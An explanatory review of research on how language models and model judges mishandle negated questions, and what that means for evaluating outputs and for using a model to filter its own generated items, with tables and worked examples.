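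Longer prompts could also have caused the gains. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, with seven models on four sets of mathematics problems. The wrong solutions in their prompts were real mistakes by weaker models. Prompts with eight problems, each with a wrong and a correct solution, usually worked better than prompts of about the same length with 14 problems and only correct solutions.

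However, the benefit was much smaller than in the earlier study. Compared with eight correct examples, adding the wrong solutions raised accuracy on new problems by 1.6 points on average. Individual results ranged from a gain of 10.7 points to a loss of 7.5. Llama 3 70B, one of the stronger models, went from 91.8% to 93.3% on GSM8K. Adding an explanation of each mistake did not help further and often lowered scores.

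Recent models may be less affected by examples of any kind. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that adding noise to the worked examples usually did little harm to Qwen2.5 models' performance on mathematics problems, especially for the 72-billion-parameter version. Wrong examples can't help a model much if it mostly ignores the examples it is given.

In 2026, the idea survives mainly in methods that compare failed attempts with successful ones. *CORE* (Nasvytis, Han and colleagues, 2026) turns the differences into short written advice and reports faster improvement than other methods on four reasoning tasks, with as few as five training problems. *ContraPrompt* (2026) improves prompts in a similar way and beat an existing method on four benchmarks, though by only 0.74 points on the benchmark where that method already scored 87.59%. *CAP-CoT* (2026) generates plausible but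 wrong reasoning for a model to learn from. These methods build on contrastive prompting without replicating it, and no published study seems to have retested Yao's one-line instruction on the leading models of 2026.

### Why these results don't contradict each other

None of these prompts asks for only a wrong answer. Chia's and Alazraki's teams never asked their models to solve a problem wrongly, and Yao's scores don't depend on whether the "wrong" answer was actually wrong. A model could therefore be bad at giving wrong answers on request and still do well on these tests.

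Giving a wrong answer is also easier in this setting. One problem asks how far Jeff walks in a week if he works five days and his office is 3 miles away. Once GPT-3.5 had written that the answer was 30 miles, it could give any other number as a wrong answer, and it chose 15. A negated question with two options has only one acceptable reply, and a model that answers immediately has to find it without first writing down the right answer.

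Yao checked 240 of GPT-4's replies by hand. In 120 of them, the "correct" answer was right, and the "wrong" answer was wrong in 112, right in four and missing in four. In the other 120, the "correct" answer was a mistake, and the "wrong" answer was also wrong in 91, right in 23 and missing in six.

Most of the 23 swaps seem to have come from false beliefs rather than confusion about what "wrong" means. Yao notes that they were typically on yes-or-no questions. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of error when asked whether a pear would sink in water, giving "yes" as the correct answer and "no" as the wrong one. Pears float, so both labels are wrong, but they are consistent with each other. But when Balepur and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 13B for the correct and incorrect options separately, it often named the same option as both.

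This makes it plausible that stating the right answer first makes the wrong one easier to give, but no experiment here tests that explanation directly. Yao compared asking for a correct answer with asking for both a correct and a wrong one, and never asked for a wrong answer alone. The nearest support comes from *Beyond Positive Scaling*, where larger models handled negated questions better with examples that first answered the question without the negation and then chose the other option.

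A direct test would give one model the same two-option questions under four instructions and score every answer: name the right option, name the wrong one, name the right one and then the wrong one, or name both in the opposite order. If the explanation is correct, the model should name the wrong option more accurately after naming the right one than when asked for the wrong one first or alone. If it does equally well in both orders, and better than when asked for the wrong option alone, the contrast itself must be helping.

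## Model judges that are asked whether something is wrong

A model judge reads one or two pieces of text, or an image, along with an instruction, and picks a verdict from a short list such as "Yes" and "No". Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang explain in *JudgeSense* (2026) that these judges have replaced human raters in much of the evaluation of language models because they are cheap and fast and agree with people fairly well on average.

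Developers often have good reason to ask a judge a negated question. "Does this response contain errors?" is a natural way to check a chatbot's replies for mistakes, and testing an image generator may require asking whether a picture omits what the user asked to exclude. If the judge understands the question, switching from "Is this accurate?" to "Does this contain errors?" should swap its Yes and No answers without changing its verdicts. In tests from late 2026, this switch often changed the verdicts as well.

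### When "Yes" stands for opposite verdicts

The *JudgeSense* benchmark measures how often a judge changes its verdict when only the wording of the instruction changes. In an early version, since withdrawn, one prompt asked whether a response contained factual errors, with "NO" meaning it was accurate, while the other prompts asked whether the response was correct. The scoring compared the answer words directly, so a judge that found a response accurate every time was counted as inconsistent for answering "NO" to the first prompt and "YES" to the others.

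The fix is to recode each answer as the verdict it stands for before comparing the answers. For "Does this contain errors?", "Yes" becomes "faulty" and "No" becomes "accurate".

| "Is this accurate?" | "Does this contain errors?" | Comparing the words | Comparing the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Inconsistent | Consistent: accurate |
| No | Yes | Inconsistent | Consistent: faulty |
| Yes | Yes | Consistent | Inconsistent |
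| No | No | Consistent | Inconsistent |

Comparing the words scores every row backwards. It penalizes judges that follow the reversed prompt and gives a perfect score to one that ignores the reversal.

Bellibatlu and colleagues noticed the problem because the reversed prompt produced almost the same rate of apparent disagreement in every judge. They argue that a rate that doesn't vary between models must come from the test. They then removed all reversed prompts, reasoning that handling a reversal tests comprehension, while their benchmark measures whether equivalent requests get equivalent verdicts.

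That is a sound reason to keep the two measurements apart, but removing the reversed pairs has a drawback, because a judge that misreads "Does this contain errors?" will fail in use whatever the failure is called. The team acknowledges that reversed pairs are among the hardest, so leaving them out can only make judges look more consistent. Their software can recode answers to reversed prompts, but the rebuilt benchmark contains none. The benchmark's 25 judges include recent Claude and Gemini models, so a reversed set would have tested stronger judges than the open-weight ones in the studies below.

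The rebuilt benchmark measures the effect of ordinary rewording, such as changing "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?" Across all such pairs of prompts about facts, judges agreed with themselves 5.7 percentage points less often, on average, than when they saw the identical prompt twice. A much larger drop in agreement after a negation is therefore unlikely to come from rewording alone.

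If the program that recodes the answers treats every reply except "Yes" as "No", it turns a refusal to answer "Does this contain errors?" into a verdict that the text is accurate. Refusals can be common. One Claude judge declined about a quarter of the items in a task about medical passages. Recoding also works only if the two questions are exact opposites. A judge could reasonably call a long report accurate and still say that it contains an error. If a question contains "not", "Yes" can confirm either the positive or the negative statement.

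### Judges of images

*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators obey prompts such as "a photo of a non-wooden bench". To find a reliable way to score the pictures, the researchers also tested eight judges that answer questions about images. A pool of 36 people labelled 600 generated pictures, with three people labelling each, and the researchers compared the judges' answers with the majority label.

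For each thing a prompt ruled out, the judges answered a plain question ("Is the bench wooden?") and a negated one ("Is the bench non-wooden?"). The researchers recoded the answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

On the 523 negated statements, the judges scored between 20.0 and 60.7 on plain questions and between 2.3 and 43.5 on negated ones. Every judge did worse on the negated form. A single person's agreement with the other two averaged 59.7, so the best judge did about as well as a person on the plain questions. But the people answered only plain questions, so nobody knows how much the negated wording would have lowered their agreement.

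The team also measured whether each judge's two answers fitted together, using the probability it gave to "Yes". If a judge is 90% sure that a bench is wooden, it should be 10% sure that the bench is non-wooden, and the two probabilities should add up to 1. The complement error is the distance from that sum:

complement error = |*p*(Yes to the plain question) + *p*(Yes to the negated question) − 1|

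If the judge gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the error is zero. If it gives 0.9 and 0.7, the sum is 1.6 and the error is 0.6. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.2 also give an error of 0.6, because their sum is 0.4, which is 0.6 below 1. The published figure for each judge is the average error over all the negated statements.

The table shows five of the judges. The last two columns are estimates worked out from the published accuracies and the share of answers that changed between the two wordings.

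| Judge | Agreement, plain | Agreement, negated | Complement error | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.7 | 43.5 | 0.225 | 18% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.4 | 28.4 | 0.364 | 36% | 2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 53.8 | 18.9 | 0.381 | 38% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.0 | 21.4 | 0.589 | 2% | 57% |
| VQAScore | 23.7 | 18.3 | 0.160 | 14% | 6% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the largest complement error, and it seems to strongly prefer "No". The last two columns show that when it said "Yes" to the plain question, it switched to "No" on the negated one about 93% of the time, but it also said "No" to most of the negated questions where "Yes" was right. Elfatairy and colleagues conclude that it mostly repeats its answer to the plain question, but it wouldn't have switched so often if it had missed the "non-". The two Qwen3-VL judges more often said "Yes" to both questions. The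 complement error doesn't distinguish these two patterns because it ignores the direction of the gap.

A judge with a low complement error isn't necessarily accurate. A judge that gave every question a probability of 0.5 would have no complement error. VQAScore had the lowest complement error of the eight judges, but it agreed poorly with people under both wordings because its answers, though consistent with each other, were often wrong.

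The form of the negation may matter here, as it did for "incorrect" and "not correct". The image prompts negate colors and materials with "non-", and relations between objects with "not". When the questions became negative, InternVL3.5-38B ranked the color and material pictures about as well as before. It got much worse at ranking pictures about the relative sizes of two objects or whether one was in front of the other. But it did not get worse on pictures about whether two objects were near each other, even though those prompts also used "not". The evidence is weak because there were only 100 pictures of each kind.

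Developers can avoid much of the problem by asking the plain question and having a program reverse the answer. In verdicts on whole pictures, where one wrong answer fails the picture, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's agreement with people from 66.5 to 74.3 and InternVL3.5-8B's from 50.2 to 69.0. No judge did better with the negated wording. Larger size helped little. InternVL3.5-38B lost 16.9 points with the negated wording, compared with 18.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

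### A decision model that kept its answer

Typed decision models return verdicts without writing any text. They take an input, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. The first, Jev, came out in September 2026 for jobs such as moderating content and routing support tickets. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) tested four open-weight imitations of Jev, along with ordinary language models that scored the same options.

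The yes/no questions came from seven tasks, such as judging whether a contract clause is unfair in a particular way. Each question had three versions: the original, one with "Is it false that" in front, and one that also told the model to pay attention to the question's polarity. LAYA-TD and VON in the table are decision models with about 400 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-1.5B is a small general language model from 2024.

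| Model | Plain question | "Is it false that…?" | The same with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 64.2% | 35.8% | 35.5% |
| VON | 73.8% | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.2% | 27.8% | 35.4% |

LAYA-TD's first two scores add up to almost exactly 100%, as they do when a model gives the same answer to both questions. The probabilities barely changed when the researchers added the negation, and the warning made no difference.

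The researchers report that LAYA-TD's decision "flipped" on 98% of the negated questions, which is a failure. They recoded the answers before counting, so a flip means that the model kept the same answer word when the question was negated, which reversed its verdict. A high flip rate is good in the results of Elfatairy and colleagues, who counted changes in the raw answers.

The accuracy of the general language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell by 41 points, against 28 for LAYA-TD, but Azizi and colleagues conclude that it was less affected because only 80% of its decisions flipped. The published figures imply that it changed its answer word, as the negation required, on about 20% of the questions, and that the new answer was right only 43% of the time. If it had understood the negation on a random fifth of the questions, about 69% of those answers would have been right, matching its accuracy on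 the questions without negation. It seems to have changed its answer mostly where its original answer was wrong.

The reversal formula from the scaling studies supports the same conclusion. Applied to Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores, it gives an impossible reversal rate of 1.08, which suggests that the model missed negations more often when it knew the answer.

The warning did raise the general model's score by nearly 8 points, but the score was still far below the model's plain accuracy.

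A related experiment suggests that prompts that redefine an answer word may be unreliable. The researchers took tasks where each option had a name and a written definition, attached the definitions to the wrong names, and counted an answer as right if it followed the definition. LAYA-TD's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 13.6%, so it mostly followed the names. An instruction such as "answer NO if accurate" also gives a familiar word an unusual meaning, and a judge might likewise follow the word's usual meaning, though the researchers did not test this.

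Misleading names did not affect VON because its software never shows them to the model. When the researchers removed the names from LAYA-TD's input, the effect disappeared. But VON was no better with negated questions, so the two faults have different causes.

Confidence scores are unlikely to reveal the missed negations. If the probability hardly changes, the model is about as confident in the reversed verdict as in the original. A system that accepts confident verdicts and sends only doubtful ones to a stronger model would accept many of these errors.

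### A high bar or a preference for "No"

A judge that rejects a lot of good work may have demanding standards, or it may be biased toward the word "No". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a way to tell the two apart. Their 1,880 questions are about whether to use a tool in a given situation, not whether a text is faulty, but the method would also work for judges.

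A fixed rule calculates an evidence score for each question, and the right answer is "Yes" if the score is above zero. Suppose a room is very dry, with humidity two steps below normal. A humidifier that adds two steps brings it back to normal, an improvement of 2, so the score is +2 and the right answer to "Is using the humidifier a wise choice?" is "Yes". An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps would leave the room five steps from normal, three worse than before, so the score is −3 and the right answer is "No".

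The researchers then fitted a curve to how often each model said "Yes" at each score:

*P*(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*E* − *τ*)))

Here *E* is the evidence score. The slope *a*, called sensitivity, measures how sharply the model distinguishes good uses of a tool from bad ones. The threshold *τ*, called the criterion, is the score at which the curve crosses 50%. A threshold above zero means the model says "Yes" less often than it should. When models answered without reasoning first, the team could measure the threshold well for 21 of them, and it was above zero for 18 of those.

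The plain question can't show whether a high threshold reflects caution or a preference for "No", because both produce fewer "Yes" answers. The team therefore asked 16 models reversed questions too, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", and recoded "No" to mean that the model would use the tool. A preference for "No" then makes a model look reluctant on the plain question and eager on the reversed one, while real caution makes it look reluctant on both. If *t* is the true threshold and *b* is the preference for "No", the two measured thresholds are:

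plain threshold = *t* + *b*

reversed threshold = *t* − *b*

The true threshold, *t*, is the average of the two measured thresholds, and the preference for "No", *b*, is half the difference between them. For example, a model with measured thresholds of +3.5 and −2.5 has a true threshold of 0.5 and a preference for "No" of 3. The model looks very cautious on the plain question, but nearly all of that apparent caution comes from its preference for "No".

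Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B fitted this description, with a preference for "No" of 3 to 4 and a true threshold within 1 of zero. The other 12 models were still reluctant after the correction. The thresholds are better for ranking models than as exact measurements, because the share of "Yes" answers never reached 50% in 9 of the 21 models, so their thresholds are extrapolated beyond the data.

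The calculation only makes sense if the model answers the reversed question as worded. A model that ignores the word "mistake" will answer "Yes" more often as the case for using the tool gets stronger, so its curve slopes downward after recoding and *a* is negative. A tester can therefore check the slope for missed reversals before separating the threshold from the answer preference.

To use this method on a judge, a tester could make versions of a good response with zero to five added errors, and ask both "Is this response acceptable?" and "Is this response unacceptable?" about each version. The judge's threshold would be the number of errors it accepts. The tester would need to repeat this for each kind of task, because a threshold on one kind doesn't seem to predict the threshold on another. Across 18 models, Dong and colleagues found almost no correlation between the threshold on their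 questions and the corresponding measure on a benchmark of when to call a software tool.

### Scoring every version of a question

Comparing two wordings of a question can miss errors that appear only in a third, so the *FramingQA* test by Kim, Bean and colleagues includes many versions of each question. Each version names either the right category or a wrong one, in a plain or negated form.

The nine models scored slightly above chance on single yes/no questions, and none answered every version of the question correctly for any text. To see where the models failed, the researchers also grouped the questions by whether the correct answer was yes or no, and counted the texts for which each model got a whole group right.

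| Model | All the "Yes" questions right | All the "No" questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Phi-3 | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Much of the success of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the first group probably comes from a bias toward answering "Yes". Averaging over all the questions hides this bias, because it raises the score on half of them and lowers it on the other half.

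The results are similar under an easier standard than getting every version right. For each wrong category, the model succeeds on a text if it correctly answers every question that names either the right category or that wrong one. The models succeeded 1% to 8% of the time.

The stricter standard lowers scores less than might be expected, because a model's errors cluster on certain texts. Mistral 7B got all the "Yes" questions right on 31% of texts, but it would have done so on only 2% if its errors had been independent.

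A question can also sway a model by naming an answer. In a multiple-choice version without negation, the models scored 55% to 62% when the question named no category. Naming the right category raised scores to between 70% and 90%, and naming a wrong one lowered them for seven of the nine models. "Does this response contain errors?" also names one possible verdict, so it could sway even a judge that understands the question. A tester can check for this by also asking a question that names both verdicts, such as "Is this response accurate or inaccurate?", with the two words in each order.

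## Using a model to filter its own output

A developer who wants 1,000 quiz questions can use self-filtering, in which a language model writes the questions and then finds and discards the faulty ones. Self-filtering has all the problems of other model judges. In addition, a model that made a mistake out of ignorance still lacks the relevant information when it checks. Much of the difficulty therefore appears even when the checking question is straightforward.

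### Choosing among its own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models are better at picking a good answer than at writing one. Each model wrote several answers to every question. The researchers scored one answer chosen at random, which measures the model's ordinary performance. They then showed the model all its answers, asked it to pick the best and scored its choice. They tested 14 models on mathematics problems (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended requests (MT-Bench).

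In 54 of 56 experiments, by the researchers' count, choosing was not reliably better than taking an answer at random. (Their table has only 55 results, because they left GPT-4 Turbo out of MT-Bench, so the figure should probably be 53 of 55.)

| Model | Mathematics, random answer | Mathematics, chosen answer | Trivia, random answer | Trivia, chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2% | 8.6% | 37.1% | 20.2% |
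| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 46.2% |
| LLaMA-3 70B Instruct | 92.2% | 92.8% | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3% | 76.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 94.3% | 79.9% | 80.1% |

These models are now outdated, and the result is a little weaker than it sounds. If a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, choosing among them can't change the score, so such questions shrink any average gain. GPT-4 Turbo also had little room to improve in mathematics. But such questions can't explain why choosing lowered LLaMA-2 7B's trivia score by 17 points. Part of that loss may come from replies in the wrong format, which the researchers scored as if the model had picked its worst answer.

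More worked examples and written reasoning made little difference to the LLaMA-2 chat models, but making the wrong answers easier to spot helped. When the researchers replaced a model's wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, the model became much better at choosing answers than at generating them. The models could therefore reject absurd answers, but not plausible ones of their own.

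Small models in 2026 still fail to select many of the right answers they generate. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B write 128 solutions to each problem in mathematics, programming and puzzles, and then score them. Their best method shuffles the solutions into groups of four, has the model score each group together, repeats this with new groups and averages the scores. It beat the strongest alternative by 2 to 7 points on mathematics and puzzles. On average, it still scored 14.3 points below a perfect selector, which would succeed whenever at least one of the 128 solutions was right.

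More checking did not close the gap, and the researchers' analysis shows why. Take one right and one wrong solution, and let *p* be the probability that the model scores the wrong one at least as high. They split this error rate into two parts:

*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part, bias, is large when the model consistently gets the pair wrong. The second, variance, is large when its ranking changes from one attempt to the next. Averaging over more checks reduces the variance, but if the model tends to get a pair wrong, the averaged ranking will be wrong almost every time. By one estimate, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error as the number of checks grows.

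Leading models could also gain from better selection among their attempts. Buvanesh and colleagues note that making five attempts instead of one on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of long computer tasks, raises the chance of at least one success by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1. They did not test how well either model identifies its successful attempts.

### Accepting its own mistakes

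Most filters judge items one at a time instead of ranking them. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. The model had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. A filter with those rates would lower the share of wrong answers from 24.5% to about 18% among the answers it kept.

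Gemma was better at spotting mistakes from elsewhere than its own. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, it scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 on plausible false answers from elsewhere and 5.08 on unrelated ones. It was also more confident in the errors it missed than in the ones it caught.

The same leniency appears with images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on medical images and found that they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. The researchers then had every model judge wrong answers from all six without telling it which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a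 model that accepts another model's error half the time would accept a comparable error of its own 70% to 90% of the time.

Models look better when they check facts that someone else proposes. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, about basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. The two abilities are hard to compare, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no verdicts right but almost no scores. Still, a filter that worked this well would be valuable.

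However, the researchers made those wrong scores themselves, so the figures probably overstate how well a model judges its own mistakes. More reasoning did not raise overall accuracy at checking. It made the GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements, and it reduced the Gemini 3 models' bias toward accepting statements.

Davidson and colleagues also found a weakness that would let outdated items through a filter. They taught smaller open models invented facts and then trained them on changed versions. The models then gave the new answer to open questions but still accepted the old one as correct too.

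### Agreement is not accuracy

Another way to test self-checking is to have a model write something with a given property and then ask whether the text has it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) had nine models write examples and non-examples of 32 concepts, such as slant rhyme. In a separate query, they asked each model whether its text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%, and o3-mini less than 2%.

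In a second test, the models wrote questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers, some of which they had made slightly wrong on purpose. The grades differed from the expected ones in 31% of cases on average. o3-mini had a near-perfect record on examples, but with these subtler errors it did no better than the rest, at 33%.

A model can be right or wrong when it contradicts its own output, so these rates don't measure how often a filter would fail. GPT-4o wrote a poem that was supposed to rhyme and then recognized that it didn't, a mistake that a filter would have caught. In another case, a model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then rejected its own answer, so a filter would have thrown away a good item.

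*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended this approach to ten models, the newest from late 2025. Four of its twelve tests are especially relevant because two use a plain question about the model's text and two use a negated one.

| What the model had to write | What it then had to judge | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| An example of a concept | Is this a valid example? | 94% |
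| A false example of a concept | Is this an invalid example? | 83% |
| An example with a list of true attributes | Does it have all of these attributes? | 89% |
| An example with at least one false attribute | Does it NOT have all of these attributes? | 96% |

One negated question got less agreement than its plain counterpart, and the other got more. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of wording, because the models judged different texts in each row. "Yes" was also the expected answer every time, so a model with a strong preference for "Yes" would have looked consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this preference from real consistency.

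Mistral Large said "Yes" to only 28% of the "invalid example" questions but to 81% of those with "NOT". Hasan and colleagues found the opposite for logic problems, where "incorrect" was easier than "not correct". Ambiguity in the task may be part of the reason. One sample text describes a woman who calls her mother's sister her second cousin, and it is not obvious whether that is an invalid example of a second cousin or a valid example of a mistake.

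Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed that its texts had all the listed attributes only 39% of the time, but it answered "Yes" to every "NOT" question. If it had ignored the "NOT", it would have answered "No" whenever it detected a false attribute. Its low score on the plain question therefore looks more like a result of strict judging or faulty attribute lists than of trouble with negation.

These tests are the closest available substitute for a comparison of filters under both wordings. No published study seems to have run the same filter on the same items, once with a plain question and once with a negated one, and compared which items it discarded.

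The "dilemma" in the title is that more self-consistent models also repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The comparison covers ten models at most, and the pattern did not hold across topics within a single model. The finding supports little more than not choosing a filter by its consistency alone.

### How missed negations spoil a filter

Without a direct comparison, an invented example can show what a missed negation would do. Suppose a model has written 1,000 items, 100 of them wrong, and correctly judges 90% of both the good and the wrong items. If the developer asks "Is this item correct?" and discards every item that gets a "No", they discard 90 wrong items and 90 good ones. Of the 820 items left, 10 (1.2%) are wrong.

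Now suppose the developer asks "Is this item wrong?" and discards every item that gets a "Yes". The model answers 30% of these questions as if they asked whether the item is correct. Of the 100 wrong items, it reads the question correctly for 70 and flags 63 of those. It misreads the question for the other 30 and flags only the 3 that it misclassifies as good. Of the 900 good items, it reads the question correctly for 630 and flags 63 of those by mistake. It misreads the question for the other 270 and flags the 243 that it correctly classifies as good.

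| Negated questions answered as if plain | Wrong items flagged | Good items flagged | Items kept | Share of kept items that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 820 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 82 | 162 | 756 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 66 | 306 | 628 | 5.4% |
| 50% | 50 | 450 | 500 | 10.0% |
| 70% | 34 | 594 | 372 | 17.7% |
| All | 10 | 810 | 180 | 50.0% |

The turning point is 50%, as in the reversal formula from the scaling studies. At that rate, the filter discards half the good items and half the bad ones, so it wastes half the work without improving quality. At 70%, the remaining items are worse than the original list.

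The loss of good items is larger and easier to notice than the rise in errors. At a reversal rate of 30%, the filter flags 372 items, about twice as many as with the plain question. A developer who expects around 100 errors should be suspicious of that count, although an overly strict judge would also flag too many items.

A filter can tolerate even less misreading when the judge accepts most of its own mistakes. With Gemma's rates from the trivia test, a plain check of the same 1,000 items would flag 32 wrong items and 18 good ones, and 7.2% of the rest would be wrong. If the model missed the negation 30% of the time, the filter would discard 320 items, and 8.4% of the rest would still be wrong, only slightly better than the original 10%.

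### When confidence makes it worse

Like the reversal formula, the example assumes that the model misses the negation equally often on every item. Sometimes the model misreads the question and also misjudges the item, so the two errors cancel. In the 30% row, this catches 3 wrong items and saves 27 good ones.

Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer under negation more often when they are confident in it. If a filter behaves the same way, and the model is usually confident when its judgment is correct, most misreadings will fall on correct judgments and few will cancel a mistaken one. Suppose all 300 misreadings fall on the 900 items the model judges correctly. The filter then flags 60 wrong items and 360 good ones, and 6.9% of the remaining items are wrong instead of 5.4%.

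The effect of a misreading also depends on whether the model classifies the item as correct or faulty. Suppose it misses the negation only for items it classifies as correct. It then answers "Yes" to "Is this wrong?" about many good items, and the filter discards them. With the same 300 misreadings, the filter would discard about 386 good items, but only 1.2% of the remaining ones would be wrong. Misreadings lower the quality of the remaining items when the model classifies an item as faulty but answers "No", so the filter keeps it.

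Nobody has measured which pattern real filters follow. Yoon and colleagues studied open factual questions, where the model has to replace an answer. The results may differ when a model judges finished items.

### Why "Which one is wrong?" is a poor filter

A developer might try to save time by showing the model several items at once and asking "Which one is wrong?" This assumes that each group contains exactly one wrong item. If 10% of items are wrong and the developer groups them at random in fives, only 33% of the groups will contain exactly one wrong item, while 59% will contain none and 8% will contain two or more.

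Even a perfect judge would do poorly if it had to remove one item from every group. In 200 groups of five, it would remove about 82 wrong items and 118 good ones. About 18 wrong items would remain, or 2.3% of the 800 left. If it judged each item separately, the same judge could remove every wrong item and keep every good one.

A real model may answer a question that doesn't fit. In the multiple-choice tests, many models picked an option when none was valid, and GPT-4o often did so even when the prompt allowed it to decline.

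Showing items together can still be useful. Buvanesh and colleagues found that models ranked solutions better when they saw several at once, but their prompt asked for a score for each solution. With a score for each item, the program can discard none, one or all of a group, though someone still has to choose the cutoff. Groups of eight made systematic errors more common on the programming problems, possibly because the models had too much to compare at once.

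### Plain verdicts and fixes in code

The simplest remedy is to ask "Is this item correct?" about each item separately and have a program discard those that get a "No". The best evidence for this comes from the image judges tested by Elfatairy and colleagues, none of which did better with a negated question. Applying that result to self-filtering is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the question contains no negation for the model to miss.

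A prompt can combine a search for errors with a plain verdict. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contains one that tells the model to look for concrete mistakes in a mathematical solution, such as bad arithmetic or a misused theorem, and then answer Yes or No to whether the reasoning is correct. It also tells the model to answer "Yes" when a suspected problem is ambiguous. That should keep more good items but miss some errors, which may be a poor choice for a model that already accepts too much.

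A judge can detect many more errors when it is told what to look for. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), the share of missing steps that a judge detected ranged from 31% to 90% depending on the prompt. Replacing a general question about errors with a prompt based on a list of error types raised detection by 48 points without more false alarms. But whoever writes the list has to anticipate the errors. Nobody seems to have compared a plain and a negated final verdict after the same search, so the advantage of a plain one remains an inference.

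Code can also correct some answers after the model gives them. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), a test of medical image models, includes a rule that changes a model's answer when exactly one option contains an explicit negation, the model chose that option, the question clearly asks about either presence or absence, and there is an unambiguous replacement. The rule removed the confusions it targeted without another call to the model, while a chain-of-thought prompt did not help reliably.

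That success is partly built in, because the rule overrides the same pattern that the test counts as an error. It also depends on fixed answer options. Asking a plain question is safer than reversing suspicious answers, because a program that receives only "Yes" after "Is this item wrong?" has no way to check whether the model read the question correctly.

### Working out the answer first

Another remedy is to have the model solve the problem itself before it gives a verdict. This should help with missed negations. In the Stanford scaling study, examples of the procedure helped larger models with them, although those models were not checking their own work.

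Filtering helps much less when the original mistake came from a false belief. Jin and colleagues had their models answer the medical questions again without seeing the first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one matched or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. A filter that flagged only disagreements would therefore catch about 21% of the errors, fewer than the 29% that the models rejected when asked directly.

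These were small models reading difficult images, and the repeat rate may be lower on tasks where a second attempt can use a different method, such as arithmetic. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a second solution as independent evidence.

A narrower check gave better results. If the second answer differed from the first, the model had to name the smallest visible difference between them. A fresh copy of the model then examined the image for that difference without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned its observation into a verdict. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the ordinary check had accepted and overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

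Whether this filtering is worthwhile depends on how many of the accepted answers are wrong. In these tests, the ordinary check had accepted more wrong answers than right ones, so the procedure removed more wrong answers than right ones. If only 100 of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, filtering at the same rates would remove 24 wrong answers and 109 right ones, and the error rate would fall only from 10% to 8.8%.

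### Asking both ways, or asking again

A developer could also ask the plain and the negated question about every item and send contradictory answers to a person or another model. The invented example suggests that this precaution often adds little. Suppose the model holds one opinion of each item, answers the plain question accordingly and misreads 30% of the negated questions. Its answers will then contradict each other on 300 items, of which 30 are wrong. That is the same 10% as in the original list, so the contradictions don't help to find the errors. Among the items that pass both questions, 1.2% are wrong, the same as with the plain question alone.

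Asking the question both ways is more useful against answer bias. A model that always says "Yes" would accept every item if asked only the plain question, but asking both ways would make it contradict itself each time. Testers already compare the two answers to evaluate judges, as in Elfatairy and colleagues' complement error. Using these contradictions to route items in a self-filter appears to be untested.

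The second question can also help if the model's opinion varies between attempts. If each verdict were independent and 90% accurate, and the model never missed a negation, only 1 wrong item would pass both checks, along with 729 good ones. But asking the plain question twice would work just as well, and Buvanesh and colleagues' findings suggest that repeated judgments are far from independent.

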